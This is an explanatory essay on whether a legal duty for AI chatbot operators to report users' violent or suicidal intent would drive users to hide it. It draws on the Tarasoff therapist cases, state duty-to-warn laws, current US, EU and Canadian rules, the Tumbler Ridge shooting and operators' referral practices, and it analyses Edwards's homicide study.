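# Would a legal duty to report threats lead AI chatbot users to hide violent or suicidal intent?

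## The therapist's duty to protect and the fear that patients would stop talking

People sometimes tell an AI chatbot that they mean to kill someone or themselves. The company that runs the chatbot (the operator) can see these conversations, and governments and courts are considering whether operators should have a legal duty to report them to the authorities (a reporting duty). Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, argues for a narrow duty, citing OpenAI's decision not to notify the authorities about a user who later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

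Therapists in many US states have had a related duty since the 1970s. It began after a killing in California, and judges and psychiatrists disagreed from the start about whether it would reduce or increase deaths. Critics reasoned that patients who expect to be reported will keep quiet, and that a therapist can do little about a danger nobody mentions. Decades later, two studies by the economist Griffin Edwards linked the laws to about 5% more homicides and 9% more teen suicides, so the disagreement is relevant to what lawmakers should ask of chatbot operators.

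### The Tarasoff case

Buckner and Firestone (2000), in *Where the Public Peril Begins*, reconstructed the case from the court opinions. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, met Tatiana Tarasoff at folk dancing classes in the autumn of 1968. She kissed him on New Year's Eve, and he took it as the start of a serious relationship. When she told him she was not interested, he became depressed, neglected his studies and told a friend that he thought of killing her by blowing up her room. He began to improve the next summer, after she left for Brazil. At a friend's suggestion, he sought help at the university's Cowell Memorial Hospital, where a psychologist, Lawrence Moore, treated him.

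On August 18, 1969, in his ninth therapy session, Poddar told Moore that he was going to kill a girl when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. Two days later Moore told two campus police officers that Poddar could harm himself or others. He also wrote to their chief, giving a diagnosis of acute and severe paranoid schizophrenia and asking the police to take Poddar to a hospital for a 72-hour emergency detention. Moore cautioned them that Poddar could at times seem quite rational. Two psychiatrists at Cowell agreed that Poddar belonged in a hospital.

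The officers took Poddar into custody, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, ordered Moore to destroy his copies and his therapy notes, and told the staff to take no further steps to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. On October 27 Poddar went to her house with a pellet gun and a kitchen knife, shot her, chased her into the yard, stabbed her to death and then called the police.

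Poddar had also stopped seeing Moore at some point before the killing. Buckner and Firestone found that the opinions in the criminal case dated this to October, after Tarasoff's return, while the state supreme court placed it immediately after the police detained him. If the supreme court was right, the best-known argument for reporting dangerous patients may also be an example of a report driving a patient out of treatment.

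Tarasoff's parents sued the university, the therapists and the police, and two lower courts ruled against them. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), a majority of the California Supreme Court revived the suit and announced that therapists have a duty to warn when they determine, or should determine, that a warning is essential to avert danger from a patient. As a second ground for liability, the majority reasoned that the defendants had to warn of the danger because they had helped to create it, since the "bungled attempt to confine Poddar may have deterred him from seeking further therapy".

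The California Supreme Court then reheard the case and replaced its ruling. Under the new one, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This duty is broader than a duty to warn. It may require telling the victim or the police, but other reasonable steps can also satisfy it. The common law does not ordinarily require one person to control another, but it makes an exception for certain special relationships, and the majority held that treating a patient creates one. The ruling freed the police from liability and gave the therapists immunity for failing to confine Poddar, which left only the claim that they had failed to warn. The court did not find the therapists negligent, but it allowed the parents to amend their complaint and continue the case.

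### What the states require

The ruling bound only California, but courts and legislatures elsewhere soon took up the idea, with differing rules. Many states have a mandatory duty, which requires the therapist to act. Others have a discretionary (or "permissive") duty, which only allows the therapist to break confidentiality. In Texas, for example, a therapist may warn the police of a threat but may not tell the victim, and faces no legal penalty for staying silent, according to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* (Herbert and Young, 2002).

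Researchers disagree on how many states fall into each group. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, trace much of the disagreement to states where a court has said it would follow *Tarasoff* if the right facts came before it. Edwards, whose classification they build on, counted Alabama and Georgia as having a duty on that basis, while Herbert and Young counted both as having no law. *Volk v. DeMeerleer Study* (2018) reports a later survey that Kuszler and Price supervised for the Washington State legislature, and Lior gives the most recent totals.

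| Survey | Mandatory duty | Discretionary duty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and Young, 2002 | 27 | 10 | 14 |
| Johnson and colleagues, 2014 | 34 | 11 | 6 |
| Kuszler and Price, survey of 2017 | 34 | 9 | 8 |
| Lior, 2026 | 29 | 17 | 4 |

Lior's totals cover the 50 states; the other surveys add the District of Columbia. Even the two counts of 34 include different states. For example, Johnson and colleagues list Iowa as having a mandatory duty, while Kuszler and Price report that Iowa's supreme court has expressly declined to adopt one. They also disagree about Illinois and New York. Any statistical comparison of states with and without the duty depends on how the states were classified.

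The mandatory states also differ over what triggers the duty. In most of them, the patient must make a serious threat of physical harm against someone the therapist can reasonably identify. Idaho's statute, as Herbert and Young quote it, requires an explicit threat of imminent serious harm or death, together with the apparent intent and ability to carry it out. Indiana, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey expected the therapist to recognize a threat in the patient's behavior or circumstances as well as in words. Johnson and colleagues found that commentators interpreted "imminent" as anything from a few days to several months.

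Wisconsin and Washington differ from other states on whom the duty protects. Wisconsin extends it to anyone the patient might foreseeably harm. Washington's supreme court took a similarly broad view in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), in which an outpatient had killed his former girlfriend and her son but had never voiced a threat against them to his psychiatrist.

A therapist can usually meet the duty by warning the victim, notifying the police or having the patient committed to a hospital, though about half of the states with a mandatory duty in Herbert and Young's survey required notice to both victim and police. Ohio also accepts a treatment plan designed to remove the threat, along with a second opinion on the risk. A 1985 California statute limited the duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and an amendment that took effect in 2013 dropped the words "duty to warn".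 According to *No duty to warn in California* (2014), a therapist there who warns both the victim and the police gains immunity from suit, but may choose another protective step if a warning seems likely to make matters worse.

### Suicide falls under other rules

*Tarasoff* concerns danger to other people. For patients at risk of suicide, the leading California case is *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), which Griffin (2011), a staff attorney for an association of California therapists, explains for practitioners. The parents of a girl who had died by suicide sued her psychiatrist, arguing in part that he should have told them about her high-risk behavior. The Court of Appeal agreed that he owed her reasonable care, including appropriate steps to prevent her suicide. But it did not require him to tell her parents what she had said in treatment, because such a duty "could well inhibit psychiatric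 treatment." Two years earlier, in *Tarasoff*, the California Supreme Court had rejected much the same argument when the threat was to someone else.

The law therefore requires a therapist to treat a suicidal patient competently, judged by what other therapists would do in similar circumstances. That means asking directly about suicidal thoughts and then choosing a response that fits the patient, such as more frequent sessions, a call to the patient's psychiatrist, help from relatives or a hospital stay. If the danger is grave enough, civil commitment allows a hospital to hold the patient involuntarily. California law also permits, but does not require, a therapist to break confidentiality to prevent a serious and imminent threat. Few states have written suicide into their duty-to-warn laws. Herbert and Young found that suicide threats triggered the duty in New Jersey, and that Minnesota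 and Oklahoma left disclosure to the therapist's discretion.

Most states' duty-to-warn laws do not require therapists to report suicidal patients, so a law that made chatbot operators report suicidal users would go further. This also complicates Edwards's finding on teen suicide, because any effect of duty-to-warn laws on suicide would probably have to be indirect, through a general loss of trust or through therapists growing wary of difficult cases.

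### The prediction of 1976

The university's lawyers and the American Psychiatric Association told the court that a duty to warn would deter violence-prone people from seeking therapy. Justice William Clark agreed in his dissent, writing that the duty was "certain to result in a net increase in violence."

Clark argued that few patients become violent, but many voice violent thoughts, partly because therapists encourage them to. Psychiatrists cannot reliably tell which threats are real, and fearing a lawsuit if they were wrong, they would resolve their doubts by giving a warning or committing the patient. This would harm many people who were not dangerous. Some would never seek treatment, others would come but hold back, and patients whose therapists had exposed them would lose the trust on which treatment depends. As a result, Clark expected a significant number of patients to become violent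 when ordinary therapy would have prevented it. His direct evidence on disclosure was limited to a survey, reported in 1962, in which five of every seven people said they would be less likely to speak fully to a psychiatrist without an assurance of confidentiality. The survey recorded only what people expected to do, and it did not look separately at people with violent thoughts.

Alan Stone made the same prediction in the *Harvard Law Review* that year. He wrote that patients would no longer trust a therapist to keep their secrets, that treatment would suffer, and that the duty would end up "reducing public safety" (quoted in Wulsin, Bursztajn and Gutheil, 1983, *Unexpected Clinical Features of the Tarasoff Decision*).

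The majority answered mostly in a footnote. It cited a law review article by John Fleming and Bruce Maximov that had called such predictions entirely speculative. It noted that lawyers had also forecast the ruin of psychotherapy in *In re Lifschutz* (1970), a case over whether courts could compel some disclosures, and that no such harm appeared to have followed. It added that since 1965 California's evidence code had denied legal privilege to what a dangerous patient told a therapist if disclosure was necessary to prevent the danger. Therapy had continued even though confidentiality was not absolute. The majority weighed the conjectural harm to treatment against the danger to the victim's life and concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

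This reply is weaker than it looks. Clark objected that the evidence code governs testimony in court, under a judge's supervision, which is very different from a therapist telephoning the police. The survival of psychotherapy after *Lifschutz* also doesn't show that dangerous patients kept talking. Patients planning a killing are such a tiny share of all patients that the profession would have been barely affected if every one of them had gone silent. But Clark had no evidence about those patients either, so his word "certain" was no better supported than the majority's confidence.

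Some writers thought the duty might help treatment. Fleming and Maximov suggested that some patients would seek care as a cry for help because the authorities would hear of it. The law professor David Wexler argued in 1979 that warnings could help by bringing the intended victim into the therapy. Wulsin and colleagues described a 20-year-old man who heard voices commanding him to kill his mother. His therapists drafted a warning letter to her and went over it with him, and he asked to speak to her before they sent it. Both were in tears by the end of the conversation, and he did not need to be committed. But he had already told his therapists about the voices, and Clark was worried about patients who would never disclose such things.

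### Concealment, avoidance and the timely warning

A duty to protect can save a life if the patient reveals the danger, the therapist takes it seriously, and a warning reaches someone who acts on it in time. Only the first two happened in Poddar's case.

The duty can backfire through concealment, when people with violent or suicidal intent hide it or stay away from the service for fear of being reported. It can also backfire through avoidance, when therapists or operators try to limit their liability by turning high-risk people away, restricting them or no longer asking them questions. Both can produce the same rise in deaths, but they call for different remedies. A promise of greater confidentiality might persuade a patient to talk, but it would not help one whom no therapist will accept. When Kuszler and Price's team surveyed mental health providers in Washington after *Volk*, half said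 they had already changed their practice, including by screening out high-risk patients. Some providers, however, were questioning patients more closely about violent intent.

If a duty to warn leads enough patients to hide their intentions, it cancels the benefit of the warnings. In an invented example, 100 patients intend to kill, and all of them would admit it to a therapist under full confidentiality. Treatment alone would stop 30 of them, and warnings would stop another 10 if everyone kept talking. Suppose the duty frightens 25 into silence, and treatment cannot stop a patient who hides the intention. Treatment and warnings together then stop 40% of the remaining 75, which is 30 people, the same number that treatment alone would stop under full confidentiality. If more than 25 hide their intention, the duty leads to more killings than it prevents. In general, if treatment alone stops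 a share *t* and warnings stop a further share *w*, the duty breaks even when the share who conceal reaches *w*/(*t* + *w*). The less treatment achieves by itself, the more concealment it takes to cancel the benefit of warnings. This calculation leaves out patients who avoid therapy altogether.

A conversation with a chatbot may not prevent as much violence as a course of therapy, and chatbot users may not react to a reporting duty as patients do. Such a duty could lead people with violent or suicidal intent to hide it, or lead operators to shut them out. It would do more harm than good if this caused more deaths than timely reports prevented.

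## What AI operators must report and what they already report

As of December 2026, neither US nor Canadian federal law requires an AI operator to tell the police when a user threatens to kill someone. Operators are allowed to do so, and some do. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. A reporting duty would therefore add to an existing practice, and users already have some reason to fear a police report.

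### US law permits reports of danger

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store electronic communications from disclosing them to the government. One exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), lets a company disclose what a user wrote if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of being killed or seriously hurt and that the emergency is too urgent to wait. This covers a user who is about to commit suicide as well as one who is about to kill someone else. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that no US law requires such a disclosure, and that Canada's federal privacy statute also permits it without requiring it.

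It is unclear whether the act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it with services like email in mind, and it applies to companies that let people send and receive communications and to companies that store or process data for the public. A chatbot operator fits the first group awkwardly, because its users are communicating with its own software. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the question open. The question has limited bearing on reporting, because 2702(b)(8) is an exception to the act's ban on disclosure. If the act does not cover chatbots, the ban does not either, and an operator would have to look to its own privacy policy and other privacy laws. Either way, the act allows an operator to report an emergency but does not require it to.

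### The duty to report child abuse material

US law does require providers to report child sexual abuse material that they know of. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, they must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. The maximum fine for a first failure to report is $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one, and it is higher for repeated violations. The statute does not require providers to search for the material. Van Dort proposes the statute as a model for reporting threats of violence.

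OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of referrals for violence that OpenAI later reported. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image, and it doesn't predict how many reports a duty covering threats would produce. An abusive image is usually evidence of a crime in itself, whereas a sentence about killing someone may come from a novel, a game or frustration after a bad day at work. Diab makes this argument in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* against copying existing reporting laws. Canada already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions, but an operator would have to predict what a person will do from fragments of text.

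### The European Union's broader duty

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general reporting duty. A hosting service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned when it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime may have already happened, be under way or be likely to happen. The duty covers hosting services of every size, although Van Dort describes it as a duty on large online platforms.

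A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. A chatbot stores what its users type, but it also writes the replies, so lawyers disagree about whether it is a host. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the act, but this does not settle whether Article 18 covers an ordinary private chat. Even if it does, it would not apply to most suicidal users, because it requires suspicion of a crime. The reporting duty also depends on what the company already knows, because Article 8 forbids member states to impose a general obligation to monitor users.

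### Tumbler Ridge

The case behind much of the current debate began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed it, according to Van Dort. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them children.

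O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. The reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, the means or the timing. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not reported the account, according to a CBS News report cited in oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*.

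OpenAI had found the account and had people read it, so the outcome depended on where the company set its reporting threshold, as Cheon and colleagues observe. A legal duty to report only credible and imminent threats would have required the same reviewers to make the same judgment, and they might well have reached the same decision. Van Dort, who supports a duty, concedes that it might not resolve cases like this one.

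A report might also have changed little. Diab points out that the police already knew the shooter. They had gone to the home several times on mental-health calls and had seized firearms there, which the lawful owner successfully petitioned to get back. But officers who knew about the guns might have found the chats more alarming than OpenAI's reviewers did, who knew only what the shooter had typed. Nobody can now establish what the police would have done. The case is also poor evidence on whether users hide their intent, since the shooter wrote freely enough to trigger the review.

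Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counted 38 Tumbler Ridge cases against OpenAI in the federal court for Northern California. Victims' families filed seven in April 2026 and thirty more on September 2, and the province of British Columbia and the local school board filed one on September 21. The province and the board want OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, counseling and a new school, among other costs. Their first claim, that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police, relies on *Tarasoff*. They allege that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the company's leaders declined.

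No court has tested these allegations, and when the province sued, none had applied the therapist's duty to an AI company. OpenAI had not yet answered the merits of any of the cases, and maintained that they should be heard in British Columbia. If the plaintiffs win on the first claim, courts could impose a reporting duty on operators that no legislature has debated, as California's high court did with therapists in 1974. Another claim, that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly, could discourage operators from promising to report at all. If courts accept that theory, publishing a referral policy would expose a company to a legal risk it could avoid by not having one.

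### Canada's bill and California's law direct users to help

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. The bill covers social media, chatbots and other online services, and creates a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Under section 51 of the first-reading text, published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. It must then direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. The bill does not require operators to report anyone to the police for threatening violence.

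Under section 58, each operator must give the commission a "digital safety plan" describing the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police of a risk to another person's life or safety. Because of the words "if any", an operator with no such criteria or processes could comply by reporting that it has none. The plan must also give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances of each notification. Most of the plan becomes public, except the circumstances of the notifications.

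The bill could still lead to a reporting duty. Section 52 requires operators to adopt whatever measures future regulations prescribe for users who express suicidal or violent intent, and a government might try to use this broad wording to require notice to the police. In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article for the Epoch Times, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues that even without such a regulation, penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to report doubtful cases to the police. He also suggests that the "crisis intervention services" in section 51 could include the RCMP, but that section directs the user to a service and does not require the operator to send anyone the conversation. He argues more convincingly that a chatbot cannot interrupt every conversation in which a user expresses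 such intent unless software checks all conversations.

The bill is still before Parliament. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that the House of Commons heritage committee would hold at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of November 16. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, has since testified (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, December 5, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill in June but considered it weaker than the province had wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

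California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach to self-harm. It applies to companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can sustain a relationship with the user. Their operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or similar service. From July 2027 they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these referrals they made, without identifying any user. The law does not require them to contact the police, a parent or anyone else about a particular user.

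### What operators do voluntarily

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure. Automated tools look for warning signs in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context and decide whether to dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health experts on difficult ones. If staff find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

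OpenAI treats suicide differently. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", to respect users' privacy. ChatGPT instead directs the person to a crisis line. OpenAI may also alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's, and in April 2026 it announced a similar feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. But no parental alerts arrived when testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts.

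OpenAI published the figure of more than 200 referrals in a post on October 30, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. O'Leary put ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so OpenAI referred roughly one user in a million per quarter, or fewer. The company has promised a fuller safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing error rates or outcomes for its referrals.

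OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plans, and linked to two news stories. In one, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who was allegedly discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt. His lawyer objects that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have protected the child, but the public record doesn't show whether the farmer would have acted.

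Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also refers users to the authorities. In September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. She said she had been using Claude as a diary, according to a Cybernews story that Cheon and colleagues cite. They consider it an open question whether words typed only to an AI qualify as threats, because some laws apply only if another person received the threat or could have seen it. The arrest also gives users a reason besides fear of a police visit to hide their intent, because the police may treat the message itself as the crime.

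### What users can learn from the policies

Cheon and colleagues examined how much of this a user could find out in advance. In October 2026 they collected 27 public documents from six US companies, including privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices. The study covered voluntary referrals to the state, but not alerts to families, answers to government requests or mandatory reports of child abuse material. Three of the researchers independently judged what each company disclosed about the danger that leads to a referral, who decides, who receives the information, how much the company hands over and what it tells the user. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments, and the majority decided the rest.

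| Operator | Dangers it may disclose | States that a person decides on referral | Limits police referrals to danger to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No | No |
| Meta | Emergencies such as a risk of death; also fraud and threats to rights or property | No | No |
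| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | No | No |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | No | No |
| xAI | Harm to personal safety, rights or property | No | No |

OpenAI's policy looks the narrowest of the six if its safety notice takes priority over its privacy policy, which also allows it to share information with governments to protect rights and property, among other purposes. OpenAI does not say which takes priority. If the privacy policy does, none of the six operators has limited referrals to danger to life or physical safety. None requires an identifiable target, discloses which facts lead to a referral, or promises to tell the user afterward. Google and xAI do not specify that the recipient might be the police.

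These findings cover written policies, and companies can be more careful in practice. Anthropic's policies do not promise that a person will review a case before a referral, but its staff did review the Florida case before referring it. Users can react only to what they know or believe, so the documents and news stories matter more for concealment than internal practice does. A user who reads these policies closely would conclude that almost any alarming message could reach the police, while users who have never read them may assume that nobody monitors their chats.

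A reporting law would thus change less than *Tarasoff* did. Therapists had a professional duty of confidentiality before 1974, and the court made an exception to it. Operators have no such duty, and they already scan conversations and refer some users. A law would affect disclosure through what it adds to current practice, such as more frequent reports, wider publicity or the inclusion of suicidal users. A law that only required operators to follow OpenAI's current criteria might add very little at OpenAI but a lot at a company that now refers nobody. Publishing precise criteria could reassure some users, because most people who vent or write fiction would learn that the criteria don't cover them.

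### How the proposed duties differ

The main proposals disagree about how certain the danger must be and who should judge it. The New York University Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* would require each operator to maintain, publish and follow a policy for handling signs of violence. Cheon and colleagues set conditions that a voluntary referral should meet, but do not propose a duty to report. Diab opposes such a duty and would have governments negotiate voluntary standards with the companies.

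| Proposal | What leads to a report | Who reviews it first | Who receives it | Duty to monitor users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Dort | A serious threat flagged by the operator's software | Experts consulted by a tipline | The tipline, then the police if the experts agree | None in the law it copies |
| New York University Center on Tech Policy | A credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence | Human reviewers | The government, with 988 as a possible route for people in crisis | No general duty |
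| Cheon and colleagues | A serious risk to life or safety, normally imminent and with an identifiable target | The operator's staff | The police, only for danger to others | None |
| Diab | Voluntary criteria agreed with police and health experts | The operator | The police | None |

Lior's narrow duty, modeled on *Tarasoff*, would apply case by case, so an operator might learn only in court what it should have done.

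Requiring a threat to be specific and imminent means that many people who are only venting aren't reported, but it can miss someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Cheon and colleagues propose an exception to address this. Even if the target or date is unknown, an operator could refer a user whose conversations reveal concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, provided that a human reviewer has confirmed that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so. The exception is sensible, but it is unclear whether it would have covered Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI hasn't described the shooter's chats or its own new criteria in enough detail.

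Van Dort would relieve operators of the hardest decisions by sending flagged content to an outside tipline. Some Canadian commentators have suggested a similar role for a digital safety commission, much as banks report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency that decides what the police should see. Diab accepts that such a body could reduce over-reporting to the police, but objects that it would still work from fragments of text, without knowing the person's psychiatric history, criminal record or access to weapons. Private conversations would also leave the company more often. OpenAI's staff now dismiss many flagged cases themselves, but under Van Dort's plan tipline staff outside the company might read them, which may not reassure users who fear exposure.

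Cheon and colleagues recommend referring self-harm cases to crisis support or emergency services rather than the police. They point out that suicide is not a crime in most jurisdictions and that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's stated practice is close to this recommendation, and a law requiring police reports of suicidal users would reverse that practice.

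### Why lawmakers avoid ordering operators to scan

None of these proposals orders operators to search their users' conversations for threats. In the United States, one reason is that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. When an operator scans conversations for its own purposes and sends one to the police, the scan is not a government search, and officers may generally look at what the company's staff have already seen.

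If a statute required operators to scan conversations, they could become the government's agents. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests by private railroads because federal regulations had required some of the tests and encouraged others. By the same reasoning, compulsory scanning could amount to a search of millions of people without a warrant or any suspicion. A user charged with a crime could then ask the court to exclude the conversation and the evidence it led to, which might leave prosecutors worse off than if operators had referred cases voluntarily.

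The government could defend scanning by citing *Skinner*, where the court upheld the tests because preventing train accidents was a special need separate from ordinary law enforcement. Courts have also not settled how much privacy people can expect in what they type to a chatbot. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to extend the special-need exception to a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police, because the program's immediate purpose was to collect evidence for law enforcement. A scanning program designed to send threats to the police would face the same objection. Canada's constitution also protects against unreasonable searches, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists that protection among the rights the bill engages.

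The child abuse statute avoids the problem by requiring providers to report the abuse they know about but not to search for it. Federal appeals courts have relied on this distinction in rejecting claims that providers who scan voluntarily are government agents. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), however, a federal appeals court treated the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the tipline for these reports, as a government body, and found that it had carried out a search when it opened an email that the provider had not opened. A tipline for violent threats might face the same ruling if its staff read conversations that only software had flagged. This is a legal reason for the operator's own staff to read those conversations first, which would also catch errors.

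But if operators must report only the threats they know about, the duty burdens the companies that look hardest for threats. An operator that never scans will seldom have anything to report. The New York University proposal would at least make each company publish an escalation policy and follow it, though a cautious company could write one that commits it to very little.

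## Homicide and teen suicide after duty-to-warn laws

Clark and the majority in *Tarasoff* disagreed over whether a duty to warn would cause more deaths than it prevented, and in 1976 neither had the data to settle it. States have since adopted the duty in different years, and a few never have, which provides some data. If the duty causes more deaths than it prevents, homicides should rise in a state after it adopts the duty, compared with states that did not change their law.

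Edwards made this comparison in his doctoral dissertation at Emory University, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), and found that a mandatory duty increased homicides by about 5%. The journal version, *Doing Their Duty* (2014), gives the same percentage. The method and estimates detailed in the dissertation support a weaker conclusion than the one he drew.

### How the homicide study works

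Edwards classified the 50 states and the District of Columbia by the kind of duty they had and the year it began. He took each one's homicide rate for every year from 1981 to 2003, using death certificates, which cover nearly all deaths. He then fitted a fixed-effects model, which compares each state with itself over time. In simplified notation, it is:

ln *h* = α*M* + β*D* + controls + state effect + year effect + state trend + error

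*h* is the number of homicides per 100,000 people in a given state and year. *M* equals 1 if the state had a mandatory duty that year and 0 if it did not, and *D* is defined the same way for a discretionary duty. Because the model uses the logarithm of the homicide rate, α and β are roughly percentage changes. An α of 0.05 means about 5% more homicides than the state would have had with no duty.

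The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana having far more homicides than Vermont under any law. The year effect removes changes that affect the whole country at once. Suppose one state adopts a duty and its homicide rate rises 25%, from 8 to 10, while the rate in a state without a duty rises 20%, from 5 to 6. The method assumes the first state's rate would also have risen 20% without the duty, so the estimated effect is 1.25/1.20, or about 4% more homicides. The state trend accounts for any steady rise or fall particular to each state.

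Edwards controlled for other things that might affect homicides, including age, race, income, unemployment, beer taxes, police spending, state politics, cocaine and the number of psychologists. Edwards also controlled for assault, robbery, car theft and suicide. If the duty leaves violent patients untreated, assaults should rise along with killings, so controlling for them would probably hide part of the effect. Controlling for suicide raises a similar problem, since Edwards later concluded that the duty increases suicide among teenagers.

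Only states whose law changed between 1981 and 2003 contribute directly to the estimates of α and β. California, where the duty began, has almost no effect on the result because its duty dates from 1976. By Edwards's dates, 26 states acquired a mandatory duty during the period, counting four whose courts had only signalled that they would adopt one. Only six acquired a discretionary duty: Alaska, Connecticut, Florida, Illinois, New York and Wyoming.

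### What Edwards found

Laws rarely take effect on January 1, so Edwards estimated the model twice, first counting the year of adoption as a full year under the duty and then counting the duty from the following year. The table gives his main estimates, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Homicides | Duty counted from | Mandatory duty | Discretionary duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Year of adoption | 0.058 (0.030) | 0.004 (0.053) |
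| All | Following year | 0.045 (0.019) | 0.013 (0.054) |
| By people other than strangers | Year of adoption | 0.123 (0.039) | 0.062 (0.114) |
| By people other than strangers | Following year | 0.095 (0.037) | 0.020 (0.108) |

The two estimates for all homicides under a mandatory duty are increases of 6.0% and 4.6%, which Edwards summarized as about 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from no effect to an increase of about 12% for the first estimate, and from 1% to 9% for the second.

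The journal article converts the 5% increase into 0.4 extra homicides a year per 100,000 people, or about 20 a year in a state of five million. At that rate, a mandatory duty in every state would mean about 1,000 extra homicides a year across the US, based on its mid-1990s population of roughly 260 million.

In the abstract of an earlier draft, written in January 2010, Edwards estimated that homicides rose by 9.5%, or 0.83 per 100,000 people. The blog post *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010) reproduces that abstract. The estimate had roughly halved by the time he finished the dissertation the next year. Economists often revise early drafts, but a change this large suggests that the result is sensitive to how the model is built.

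Edwards found no effect for discretionary duties. But because he had so few states to study, his first estimate is compatible with anything from 10% fewer homicides to 11% more, a range that easily includes his estimate for mandatory duties. He concluded that replacing a mandatory duty with a discretionary one, or with none, should reduce homicides, but his figures do not establish that a discretionary duty is safer.

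The estimates for killings by people other than strangers are larger, at 13% and 10%. Edwards expected this because most states require a threat against someone the therapist can identify, and patients are more likely to name a person they know. In the states he classed as mandatory, 13% of the average non-stranger rate is about 0.45 homicides per 100,000 people, and 6% of the average overall rate is about 0.39. These two figures should be close if the duty increases killings and nearly all the extra victims know their killers.

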